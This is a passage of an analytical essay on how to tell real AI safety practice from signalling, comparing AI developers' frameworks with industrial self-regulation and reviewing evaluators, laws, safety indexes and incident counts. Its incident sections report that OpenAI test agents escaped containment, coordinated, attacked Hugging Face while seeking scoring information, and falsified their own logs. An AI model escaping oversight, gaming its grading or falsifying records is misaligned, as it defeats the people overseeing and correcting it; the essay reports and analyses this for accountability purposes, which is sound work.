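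BP's target produced less lasting change. The company increased its low-carbon investment after 2020, but later reversed much of that plan along with the production cut. A software safeguard is fairly cheap to keep once it exists, whereas BP had to give up profitable oil every year to keep its promise.

The RSP also had influence outside Anthropic. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted one. They also say these frameworks provided a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Anthropic notes that governments have begun to require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. That is a real achievement for a voluntary policy, though a duty to publish a framework is much weaker than a promise to pause.

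Christensen and colleagues give less attention to what people might have done without the promise. One critic of the RSP estimated that about 60 per cent of the AI safety field's talent and money went into plans built around conditional commitments and the tests to support them, rather than into campaigning for direct limits on AI development. Others thought he was exaggerating, and Karnofsky saw almost no political appetite for such limits. If the critic is right, the promise drew effort away from rules that Anthropic could not have rewritten, although the field lost little by choosing the RSP if Karnofsky is right about the politics.

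A forcing function also works only while employees believe the rule will hold. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards in version 3.0 and promised regular reports on the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company also paused some training later in 2026. But for future safeguards, Anthropic now relies heavily on a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it says are not hard commitments. An engineer who wants to delay a product can no longer point to a general rule that requires a pause.

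In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met two of the Roadmap's goals by launching some ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on how better data retention policies could improve its safeguards. Both are easy to verify, but neither makes a model safer by itself. A harder goal is for Anthropic to develop a way of attacking its own safeguards that finds more weaknesses than the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. It could miss this goal, and it has promised to say publicly whether it does.

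## Outside checks and penalties for false claims

Anthropic has promised to say publicly whether it meets its safety goals, but it will be reporting on itself. Outsiders can make such a report more trustworthy by inspecting the company or by punishing it for false statements. Older industries have tried both. The most closely studied case is an American chemical industry programme that began without inspectors and added them 16 years later.

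### The chemical industry's voluntary code

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The accident damaged the reputation of the whole industry, because few people beyond a plant's neighbourhood distinguished one chemical company from another. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. The main trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme all its members had to join.

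Members accepted ten principles and more than 100 management practices in areas such as pollution, process safety and emergency planning. The rules set out what a company had to organise, but the company decided how much to achieve. For example, members had to keep reducing waste, but no rule set the amount. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a company could comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress every year. The association, whose approach one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", had never expelled anyone for falling short.

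King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies, using a federal database in which factories report their toxic emissions. Their data covered 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 belonged to the association in 1990 and 160 in 1996. The reported chemicals ranged from phosgene, a war gas, to food colouring, so the researchers weighted each one by its toxicity, with one pound of arsenic counting as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then scored each plant on how far its emissions were above or below their estimate of what was normal for its size and line of business.

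Members tended to be larger, better known and dirtier than other companies. They also improved more slowly on this score after 1990, by 0.045 points a year, a small difference given that yearly changes had a standard deviation of about 0.4. The difference was no longer statistically significant under a method that compares each company with itself over time. However, few companies joined or left after 1990, so that method had few changes in membership to analyze.

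The difference in total emissions is larger. After the programme began, non-members sped up their yearly reductions by about 11 percentage points, compared with only about 2 for members. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. A member could therefore truthfully advertise both a large reduction and its membership in Responsible Care, although companies outside the programme were improving faster.

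King and Lenox suggest that the programme worked as a "smoke screen" because it made careful and careless companies look alike, and a member that had an accident could cite its membership as evidence of good intentions. But they warn that members may have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies did, which would make members look dirtier than they were.

A later study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, was harsher. Because dirtier companies were more likely to join, they used instrumental variables to isolate the effect of joining. An instrumental variable affects whether a company joins but has no other link to pollution at the plant in question. One they used was the characteristics of the company's other plants.

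The version they published in 2013 covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. It estimates that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Plants in the sample were cutting pollution by about 4 per cent a year, so the difference equals three to four years of ordinary progress. The exact size is uncertain, since an earlier version put the rise in pollution intensity at 7 to 9 per cent, against 15.1 per cent in the final one. The instrument may also be flawed, because a company that manages its other plants badly may manage this one badly too.

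The same two researchers reached a much more favourable conclusion about accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69.3 per cent. When they matched members' plants with similar non-member plants, the estimate dropped to 0.66. They put the fall in process safety accidents and breaches of the codes at 5.75 per 100 plants. That is more than the fall in all accidents, so the figures are best treated as rough.

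Both methods still suggest that Responsible Care made accidents less likely. This may be because an explosion is very expensive for the company, whereas the neighbours bear most of the harm from routine pollution. Companies would then have had a financial reason to follow good advice on preventing explosions, even without an inspector.

The programme also protected members' reputations. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others after the industry set up the programme. This benefited the companies, but it doesn't show that the public was any safer.

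### After certification became compulsory

The association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, announced major changes in 2002. Lenox presented the research that year, and Yosie replied for the industry in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). He said the industry had replaced the old codes with a "modernized management system" and added a security programme with outside verification. From 2005, every member also had to hire an accredited firm to certify its management system, and to renew the certificate every three years.

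This seemed to answer the critics. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King listed impartial checks among the features of successful programmes. According to a government report he cited, his work with Lenox helped Responsible Care achieve its promise.

The later evidence is less encouraging. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They compared the change in members' emissions after 2005 with the change at other plants:

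Effect of certification = change at members' plants − change at other plants

If members and the comparison group both cut their emissions by 20 per cent, the estimated effect is zero, however large the members' cut looks by itself. On average, the researchers found no detectable effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) also found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities, though accidents are rare enough that a study could miss a modest improvement.

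The auditors' task helps explain the result. In an earlier draft of the emissions study, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) write that certification requires a company to have a system for setting goals and checking progress, but does not limit its emissions. A company could honestly pass the audit and pollute as much as before, which is means–ends decoupling. Certification may also have added little to what members already had to do, because by 2002 the law required 75 per cent of the original Responsible Care activities, up from 13 per cent in 1988.

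Audits of management systems can still work. The same draft cites two careful studies of ISO 14001, the international standard that the chemical certificate was modelled on. Both found that certified plants reduced pollution more than uncertified plants did.

### Why nuclear operators took their inspectors seriously

American nuclear power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Its teams, which include experienced staff from other companies, visit each plant about every two years, watch the operators at work and grade the plant. INPO keeps the grades confidential but lets chief executives see how their plants compare. Joseph Rees, who wrote a book about INPO, concluded that it had greatly reduced the risk of accidents.

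The chemical association could also embarrass its members, and it relied on meetings where good performers could press poor performers to improve. INPO had stronger support from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors and which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". According to King and Lenox, INPO twice shared its assessment of a plant with the commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

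Operators also had financial reasons to care about one another's plants. Under federal law, if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, every reactor operator in the country must help pay. The operators' mutual insurer requires them to belong to INPO and considers INPO's grades when setting premiums. A chief executive who ignored a bad grade risked higher premiums as well as a visit from the regulator.

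INPO worked under unusually favourable conditions. Nuclear operators were few, and regulation limited competition among them, so a company that spent more on safety was unlikely to lose customers to a careless rival. The government also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from INPO. Frontier AI developers are also few, but they compete fiercely, they have no shared liability pool, and no American regulator licenses their models.

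### Evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would bring in independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman soon promised the same for OpenAI. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have prevented the incident in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Apollo is an outside evaluator, so it has an interest in the argument, but the timing supports it, because the danger arose much earlier in development than those tests take place.

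Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, which will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four assessors:

- Apollo will place six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them.
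- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the company's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

OpenAI's terms are narrower than Altman's pledge suggested. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, citing TechCrunch, reports that Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. OpenAI can withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold it just because it is unfavourable.

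Apollo also needs OpenAI's formal confirmation before it publishes anything it learned from employees, unless it can establish the point independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so. It can also list the questions it could not assess and explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right an essential part of the pilot. It helps protect against selective disclosure because readers can at least see where evidence is missing.

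In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement does not meet Altman's commitment to employee-level access. That seems right, since a company doesn't normally choose which colleagues an employee can question. OpenAI presents the work as support for its commitments under the White House accord, which are less demanding than Altman's.

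Outside checks also depend on what employees are willing to tell evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed his account. A company needs to protect its secrets, but evaluators will learn less from staff who think they could lose their jobs for talking to them.

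The arrangements also differ in what can happen after a bad finding.

| | What outsiders examine | What can follow a bad finding |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care certification | Management systems at headquarters and plants | Loss of the certificate and, in principle, of membership |
| INPO | A plant's operations | Pressure from other chief executives, higher premiums, action by the regulator |
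| METR at Anthropic | Much of what an employee could see | A published assessment |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Agreed claims, models and periods | Two published reports, possibly with redactions |

The AI evaluators have better access than the chemical auditors and can tell the public more than INPO does. But their main power is to publish, and they rely on customers, investors or officials to act on what they report. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on a developer's decisions.

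### Who pays, and who sets the standard

An auditor who depends on the company for future work has a reason to report favourably on it. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in Gujarat, India, where polluting factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from payment alone.

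AI developers have not yet settled how to pay their evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's evaluation directly and is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold shares in the developer or depend on it. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, but it would still lose valuable business if the two fell out. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial dealings with the developers they assess.

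Outside evaluators are limited by staff and time as well as money. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said that METR's six people could not audit a whole frontier developer. He said they would spend most of their time reading and would inevitably leave some areas unexamined. Krell's firm sells security services, but his point about staffing is hard to dispute. An evaluator that has time to check only one training run should say that its conclusions cover only that run.

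An honest, well-staffed auditor can still apply a weak standard. Chemical companies wrote the Responsible Care codes themselves, and AI developers write their own safety frameworks. After Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, an auditor checking compliance would have had to use the new, easier wording, and the audit report would have looked no worse.

State legislators have proposed making some of these checks less voluntary. Illinois's SB 315 would require annual independent audits of frontier developers from 2028, so a developer could not end the inspections when they became awkward. The Illinois audits could repeat the weakness of the chemical certificates, however, if auditors only check whether a developer followed its own framework. California's AB 1405 would create a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. The register would help people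 spot unqualified or dishonest auditors, but it would not by itself change who pays them.

### What the law forbids a developer to say

California's SB 53, a transparency law that Anthropic endorsed, bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time are exempt. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can bring a case.

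In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project tried to use the law against OpenAI, accusing it of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for a model with high cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if such a model could also work autonomously for long periods, that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had complied with the law. Proving that a company lied about following a rule is hard when the rule has two plausible readings, which weakens the ban and gives developers a reason to write vaguely.

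On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The state says OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. It alleges that the company ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that its agents had already escaped. OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

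If the state is right, there was a clear gap between what OpenAI claimed and what it did. Under the unfair competition law, the state doesn't have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive, only that its statements were likely to mislead the public. Company logs and staffing records could show how constant the oversight was. But The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports the state's complaint that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

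OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit singled out the company over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". He also said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has yet tested the allegations. Pointing out that other developers have the same problem is a fair answer to the charge that OpenAI was unusually careless, but a weaker answer to the charge that it misdescribed its oversight.

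The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against deceptive business claims anywhere in the United States, was also investigating several AI developers, an official confirmed in September 2026. Even if the FTC proved deception, it could usually obtain only an order to stop for a first offence, and fines would follow if the company broke that order.

Companies may find it harder to mislead investors without penalty. When a company first sells shares to the public, it has to file a document describing its business and risks. Buyers who lose money can sue over an important false statement in that document without proving that the company intended to deceive them. Developers preparing to list their shares will therefore have to word safety claims more carefully in this filing than in a blog post. "We take safety seriously" is probably too vague to support a lawsuit, but "we test every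 model before internal use" could support one if it were untrue.

Lawsuits that accuse companies of misleading investors can still fail. New York's attorney general accused ExxonMobil of telling investors that it planned for one future cost of carbon emissions while using a lower one internally. In 2019 a judge ruled that the state had not shown that this would have misled a reasonable investor about anything important. Securities law protects investors, so a false safety claim that doesn't affect the shares' value may go unpunished.

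Consumer law helped campaigners more in France. In October 2025 a Paris court found that TotalEnergies had misled consumers by claiming to be a major player in the energy transition and to aim for carbon neutrality by 2050 while it was still expanding oil and gas production. Greenpeace France, Friends of the Earth France and Notre Affaire à Tous brought the case. TotalEnergies argued that consumer law did not apply because these were corporate statements rather than advertising. The court did apply it to the statements on the company's consumer website, but rejected the groups' complaints about natural gas and biofuels.

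The court made the same comparison as the researchers who study oil companies' capital spending. It also accepted that a promise about 2050 could mislead customers today. It awarded each group only €8,000, a trivial sum for a company that earned more than $15 billion in 2024. Its order to remove the claims, with a penalty of €10,000 for each day of delay, was more useful. An AI developer that tells customers it is on a safe path to more powerful systems could face a similar argument, if a court had some way to judge whether its practices matched the claim.

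In November 2026, Public Citizen, the Alliance for Secure AI and other groups filed a lawsuit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They want the court to stop the companies from developing and deploying certain advanced models, Legal Reader reports. The groups argue that the companies know they can't reliably control their systems, and cite years of executives' own warnings about catastrophe.

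A company that warns of a serious danger and continues anyway should explain why. But if its warnings become the main evidence against it, its lawyers will advise it to stop giving them. Lyon and Maxwell's model predicts this kind of silence. SB 53 limits the problem by requiring large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, so they can't avoid the subject altogether.

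## Why the gap is hard to measure for AI developers

Developers' summaries of catastrophic risk are hard to judge because there is no agreed way to measure that risk. In the oil industry, people who disagree about how much BP should produce can still check whether its production fell by 40 per cent if they have the figures, because a barrel is a standard unit. No comparable measure exists for the chance that an AI model helps someone release a pathogen or escapes its developer's control.

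| | An oil company's emissions | Catastrophic risk from an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Tonnes of carbon dioxide | Could be deaths, dollars or the probability of a particular event |
| Baseline | The company's emissions in an earlier year | What would have happened without the model, which is a guess |
| Denominator | Barrels produced | Could be releases, users, conversations or hours of work by AI agents |

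These choices can change the result. Suppose one developer's model causes one serious accident in a year with a billion conversations, and another's causes one in a year with 10 million. The first developer looks a hundred times safer per conversation, but no safer per year. The baseline is just as hard to choose, since Meta's framework and Anthropic's first policy differed over whether to discount help that a competitor's model already gives.

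Refinery explosions are also rare, but engineers can estimate their likelihood from records of how often valves, pipes and alarms fail at many plants. AI developers have no such records. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wants proof that developers can keep the yearly risk of losing control of AI to one in a hundred million. He compares this to the requirements for nuclear reactors. According to Russell, the companies admit the risk could be one in ten, one in five or one in three, and can't justify those numbers.

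### What a clean record can show

A developer might answer that it has released many models without a catastrophe. To see how much that proves, suppose that each release has the same chance *p* of causing a catastrophe and that the releases are independent. The chance of getting through *n* releases without one is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The usual statistical convention is to rule out any value of *p* that would have made the clean record less than 5 per cent likely. The highest value that survives is the one for which

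(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small risks, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

| Releases without a catastrophe | Highest risk per release not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Twenty clean releases therefore rule out only risks above about 14 per cent (15 per cent by the shortcut). A developer that released four major models a year would need 75 years of clean releases to show that its risk was below 1 per cent. Meeting Russell's standard this way would take about 300 million years.

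The 14 per cent is an upper limit, and the true risk could be far lower. But as with refineries, a clean record does little to distinguish careful developers from careless ones.

Even this calculation is too generous, because it treats every release as another trial of the same product. Developers keep making their models more capable, so a clean record with old models is weak evidence of how safe the next one will be. If the risk doubled with each release and reached 20 per cent on the twentieth, the developer would still have about a 65 per cent chance of a clean record across all twenty, and its next release would carry a 40 per cent risk.

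The releases aren't independent either. Developers reuse training methods and safeguards, so twenty models may share one flaw that has not yet caused harm. Some harm may also come years after the developer has counted a release as harmless, for example if someone misuses a downloadable model.

A clean record is weak evidence, so a developer can't use it to prove that its models are safe. Critics also can't treat the lack of proof as a sign that the risk is high.

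### Who decides what counts as safety

Even with better data, it would be unclear what to measure. The reader who warned Vaintrob that her new word could become a weapon also argued that the analogy with greenwashing fails because outsiders can look at a company's carbon emissions or how it treats its animals, but nobody knows the correct way to make AI safe. That makes it hard to show that a developer is doing it wrong.

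Vaintrob doubted that people know as much about the right approach to climate or animal welfare as he implied. She had a point. People can disagree about whether building a gas-fired power station helps the climate, though they can at least agree on how much carbon dioxide it emits.

AI researchers disagree even about which research reduces risk. For its Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute asked seven outside reviewers to grade AI companies. One criticised interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, as a main safety strategy because detecting a problem doesn't prevent it. A reviewer also objected to relying mainly on alignment. Some of the worst harms so far, including suicides and cyberattacks, arguably involved models that were too eager to please their users. A developer could spend heavily on both kinds of research and still be judged by one expert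 to have neglected safety.

Military work raises the same difficulty. The index counts it under current harms, but eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* points out that the panel's view isn't evidence that military use alone makes a model unsafe. Someone who believes military AI deters wars might count a defence contract as a contribution to safety.

The objection from Vaintrob's reader is strongest against critics who accuse a company of safety-washing only because they prefer another research programme. It is much weaker when a developer has broken its own rule. If a developer has kept its rules but a critic thinks they don't reduce the danger, the critic has to name the danger and explain why the rules don't address it.

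Developers can misuse the objection too, by answering every criticism by saying that experts disagree. But if nobody knows how to make advanced AI safe, developers don't know either, and they shouldn't tell the public that their models are safe.

### Two attempts to grade developers

The Future of Life Institute graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Its staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a survey, which five completed. Reviewers then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best, deciding for themselves how much each indicator mattered. The institute averaged each company's grades within each area, then averaged the area grades.

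Anthropic came first with a C+, while DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI failed. No company scored above a D+ on existential safety, which covers plans and research for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities.

The institute also concluded that safety rhetoric "outpaces revealed behavior" at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. Most of the evidence concerns politics. Reviewers contrasted the public messages of Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, with Google's conduct on policy, which one reviewer called "largely uncooperative". They criticised OpenAI for opposing SB 53 and for changing its position on Illinois legislation within a month. They also saw a gap between what Elon Musk said and what xAI did.

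This is fair evidence of inconsistency, but it is a judgement, not a measurement. The index has no score for rhetoric that could be compared with a score for behaviour. Li and colleagues had both for oil companies. A company could also lobby against a safety law and still test its models carefully.

SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management, took a narrower approach. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, its researchers Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether a company states how much risk it will accept in each area. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others checked it for consistency.

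The scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a field much younger than aviation. But they also calculated that a company could score 54 per cent, three times the median, by copying the best existing practice on every criterion.

### Whether the graders agree

Five companies appear in both assessments. The table also includes the grades the Future of Life Institute gave their safety frameworks a year earlier.

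| | Index: overall, summer 2026 | Index: framework, summer 2025 | Index: framework, summer 2026 | SaferAI: framework, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C | B− | 34% |
| OpenAI | C | C | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C | D+ | C | 20% |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C− | 21% |
| xAI | F | D+ | D | 16% |

The two rankings are almost the same, with only Google DeepMind and Meta changing places, but they are not independent. The institute used SaferAI's framework indicators and evidence, though its own reviewers chose the grades. SaferAI's earlier ratings, which gave these five companies nearly the same scores, are no more independent, since they came from the same organisation.

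The scores are harder to compare than the rankings. Anthropic received a C+ from the reviewers, which sounds like a modest pass, and 34 per cent from SaferAI, which sounds like a failure. The reviewers graded against their own idea of adequate practice, while SaferAI used a deliberately demanding standard that no AI developer comes close to meeting.

The two assessments mostly agree on the frameworks' specific weaknesses. Both list vague danger thresholds, little independent oversight, and provisions that let developers relax their safeguards if competitors don't have similar ones. Readers can confirm these weaknesses in the frameworks themselves, so these findings deserve more confidence than any overall score.

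Anthropic's framework grade rose from C to B− in the year it dropped its general promise to pause. Grades for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also rose, although those companies had weakened commitments too. The newer frameworks are fuller, and the panel and evidence changed a little between editions, which may explain the higher grades. But someone who looked only at the grades would have thought the commitments had become stronger.

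### What the scores leave out

Stelling and colleagues assessed only the text of the frameworks, a limit they acknowledge. A company could score well for defining a danger threshold even if it set the threshold so high that no model would ever reach it. It could also score well and then ignore its own policy. They note that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, although it had promised in its framework to share test results. Conversely, a company with good private practices would score badly if its public document gave little detail.

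Besides documents, the index considers how companies have behaved and how they score on outside benchmarks, some of which partly measure capability. For example, reviewers marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, even though its written whistleblower policy looked reasonable. They gave xAI a failing grade on current harms, citing reports that people had used Grok to create sexualised images of others, including minors.

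Much of the remaining evidence comes from the companies. The Future of Life Institute says it can't verify their claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. It also didn't assess how well companies protect their models from theft, because they rarely disclose enough to judge.

Relying on published policies can be unfair to companies in some countries. Developers in China must follow binding rules on matters such as security assessments and the labelling of AI-generated content, so they may have less reason to publish voluntary commitments. The institute therefore gave its reviewers a guide to Chinese law. But the institute found no binding national rule in China that explicitly covers frontier AI risks, so the law doesn't fully make up for a company's missing framework.

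The index rewarded OpenAI for the breadth of its testing without showing whether the company could run those tests safely. In early July 2026, the institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, praising its wide range of tests and its use of outside testers. Within days, agents in one of OpenAI's tests had begun the activity that led to the attack on Hugging Face. The reviewers had noticed part of the problem and warned that developers were neglecting the risks of using models internally before release.

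### Graders with opinions

The Future of Life Institute openly wants the index to create "reputational pressure" on companies. The institute also campaigns for AI regulation and promotes a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. The index's 37 indicators include endorsing that statement and answering the institute's survey. A company can therefore lose credit for disagreeing with the institute's politics or declining to help with its research.

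The effect is probably small, but it could change a letter grade. The statement is one of ten indicators in one of six areas, so with equal weights it would account for about 1.7 per cent of the overall score, or at most 0.07 points on the 4.3-point scale. Anthropic was 0.04 points short of a B−, OpenAI was 0.02 short of a C+, and xAI was 0.05 short of a D−. The reviewers' actual weights could make the effect larger or smaller, and outsiders can't check because the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

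Some reviewers are also campaigners. Sneha Revanur founded Encode, a youth organisation that lobbies for AI regulation. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several members of the panel have serious concerns about advanced AI. This doesn't make their grades wrong, since people who study a danger closely often worry about it. But a panel with more sceptics of catastrophic risk would probably have given less weight to existential safety.

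Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-weight models, whose users can choose which safety controls to add. This is a reasonable complaint about indicators designed for companies that run their own models, but it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published a safety framework, which Stelling and colleagues say it had committed to producing.

SaferAI also has a conflict of interest, which its researchers disclosed: it helped write the framework of G42, an AI company that came third in its study. Even if the researchers scored fairly, G42 would be likely to do well, because SaferAI had advised the company and also chose the criteria. Readers can at least check the result, because the study gives a quotation and a reason for each of its 780 scores.

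The developers have a much stronger interest in the outcome than either group. Critics should treat the scorecards as informed opinions and check the evidence behind a grade before repeating it.

### Incidents as evidence of results

Unlike a policy document, an incident can show whether a safeguard worked. In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents, which it meant to keep separate from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. They seem to have been looking mainly for information about how OpenAI would score the test.

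This was a clear failure of containment, similar to a leak at a refinery, though much less serious than a catastrophe. Outsiders can also compare this specific incident with OpenAI's assurances about the control and oversight of its experiments.

Turning the attack into a measure of risk is much harder. Critics could count it as one incident, because the agents coordinated through a shared message board, or as 700, because that many took part. They could then divide that count by the number of agents in the test, the number of tests OpenAI ran that year or the hours its agents worked. The agents also had instructions to practise hacking, so their behaviour can't show how often an ordinary chatbot would do anything similar.

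The records were not fully reliable because agents worked out how to falsify the logs of their own actions. METR found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the logs it evaluated. The investigators also had far too much material to read, so they gave much of the analysis to other AI agents, which were often unreliable.

OpenAI controlled much of the investigation. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at the company. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and excluded its planned fixes, earlier incidents in training and a later breach of its own systems. It could also remove any non-public information from their report. METR said that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions.

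METR also admitted worrying that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators again. This influenced some of its decisions about drafting and redactions, though it stood by its findings. In the discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, one reader blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted investigators to have the access and independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has also called for deeper inquiries, which could take months, into whether particular training had encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's fixes would work.

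### Why more reports can mean better practice

Anthropic's agents also broke into outside systems in 2026. It would be tempting to count each developer's incidents and call the one with the fewest the safest. But the public count depends on what a developer notices and discloses as well as on what happens:

public count = incidents × share noticed × share disclosed

In this invented example, the developer with four times as many incidents has the better public record.

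| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 10 | 40 |
| Share noticed | 90% | 25% |
| Share of those disclosed | 100% | 40% |
| Public count | 9 | 4 |

A rising incident count at one developer is just as ambiguous. It could mean that safeguards are getting worse, that monitoring has improved or that the company is running more agents. A rate per million hours of agent work would correct for the increase in agents, provided developers published the hours and agreed on what counts as an incident.

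Who first noticed an incident helps show whether a developer's safeguards work. A developer that finds a small breach through its own monitoring and reports it has shown that at least one safeguard works. According to California's lawsuit, OpenAI learned of the July attack from Hugging Face, which suggests that OpenAI's monitoring failed as well as its containment. Incidents with outside victims are harder to keep quiet, so they allow a fairer comparison between developers than minor internal problems do.

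SB 53's requirement to report serious incidents should make large developers' disclosures more consistent, but developers can't report incidents they never notice.

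## Criteria for telling risk reduction from signalling

Outsiders can't yet measure how much danger a developer has removed, so they have to judge the developer by its actions. Some actions are much better evidence than others, and one theory that helps explain why is signalling theory, which the economist Michael Spence set out in 1973.

Spence's main example was hiring. An employer can't see in advance who will work well, and every applicant claims they will. A degree can still separate strong applicants from weak ones if studying is so much harder for weak applicants that the job isn't worth the effort to them. In Spence's model, this works even if the degree teaches nothing useful.

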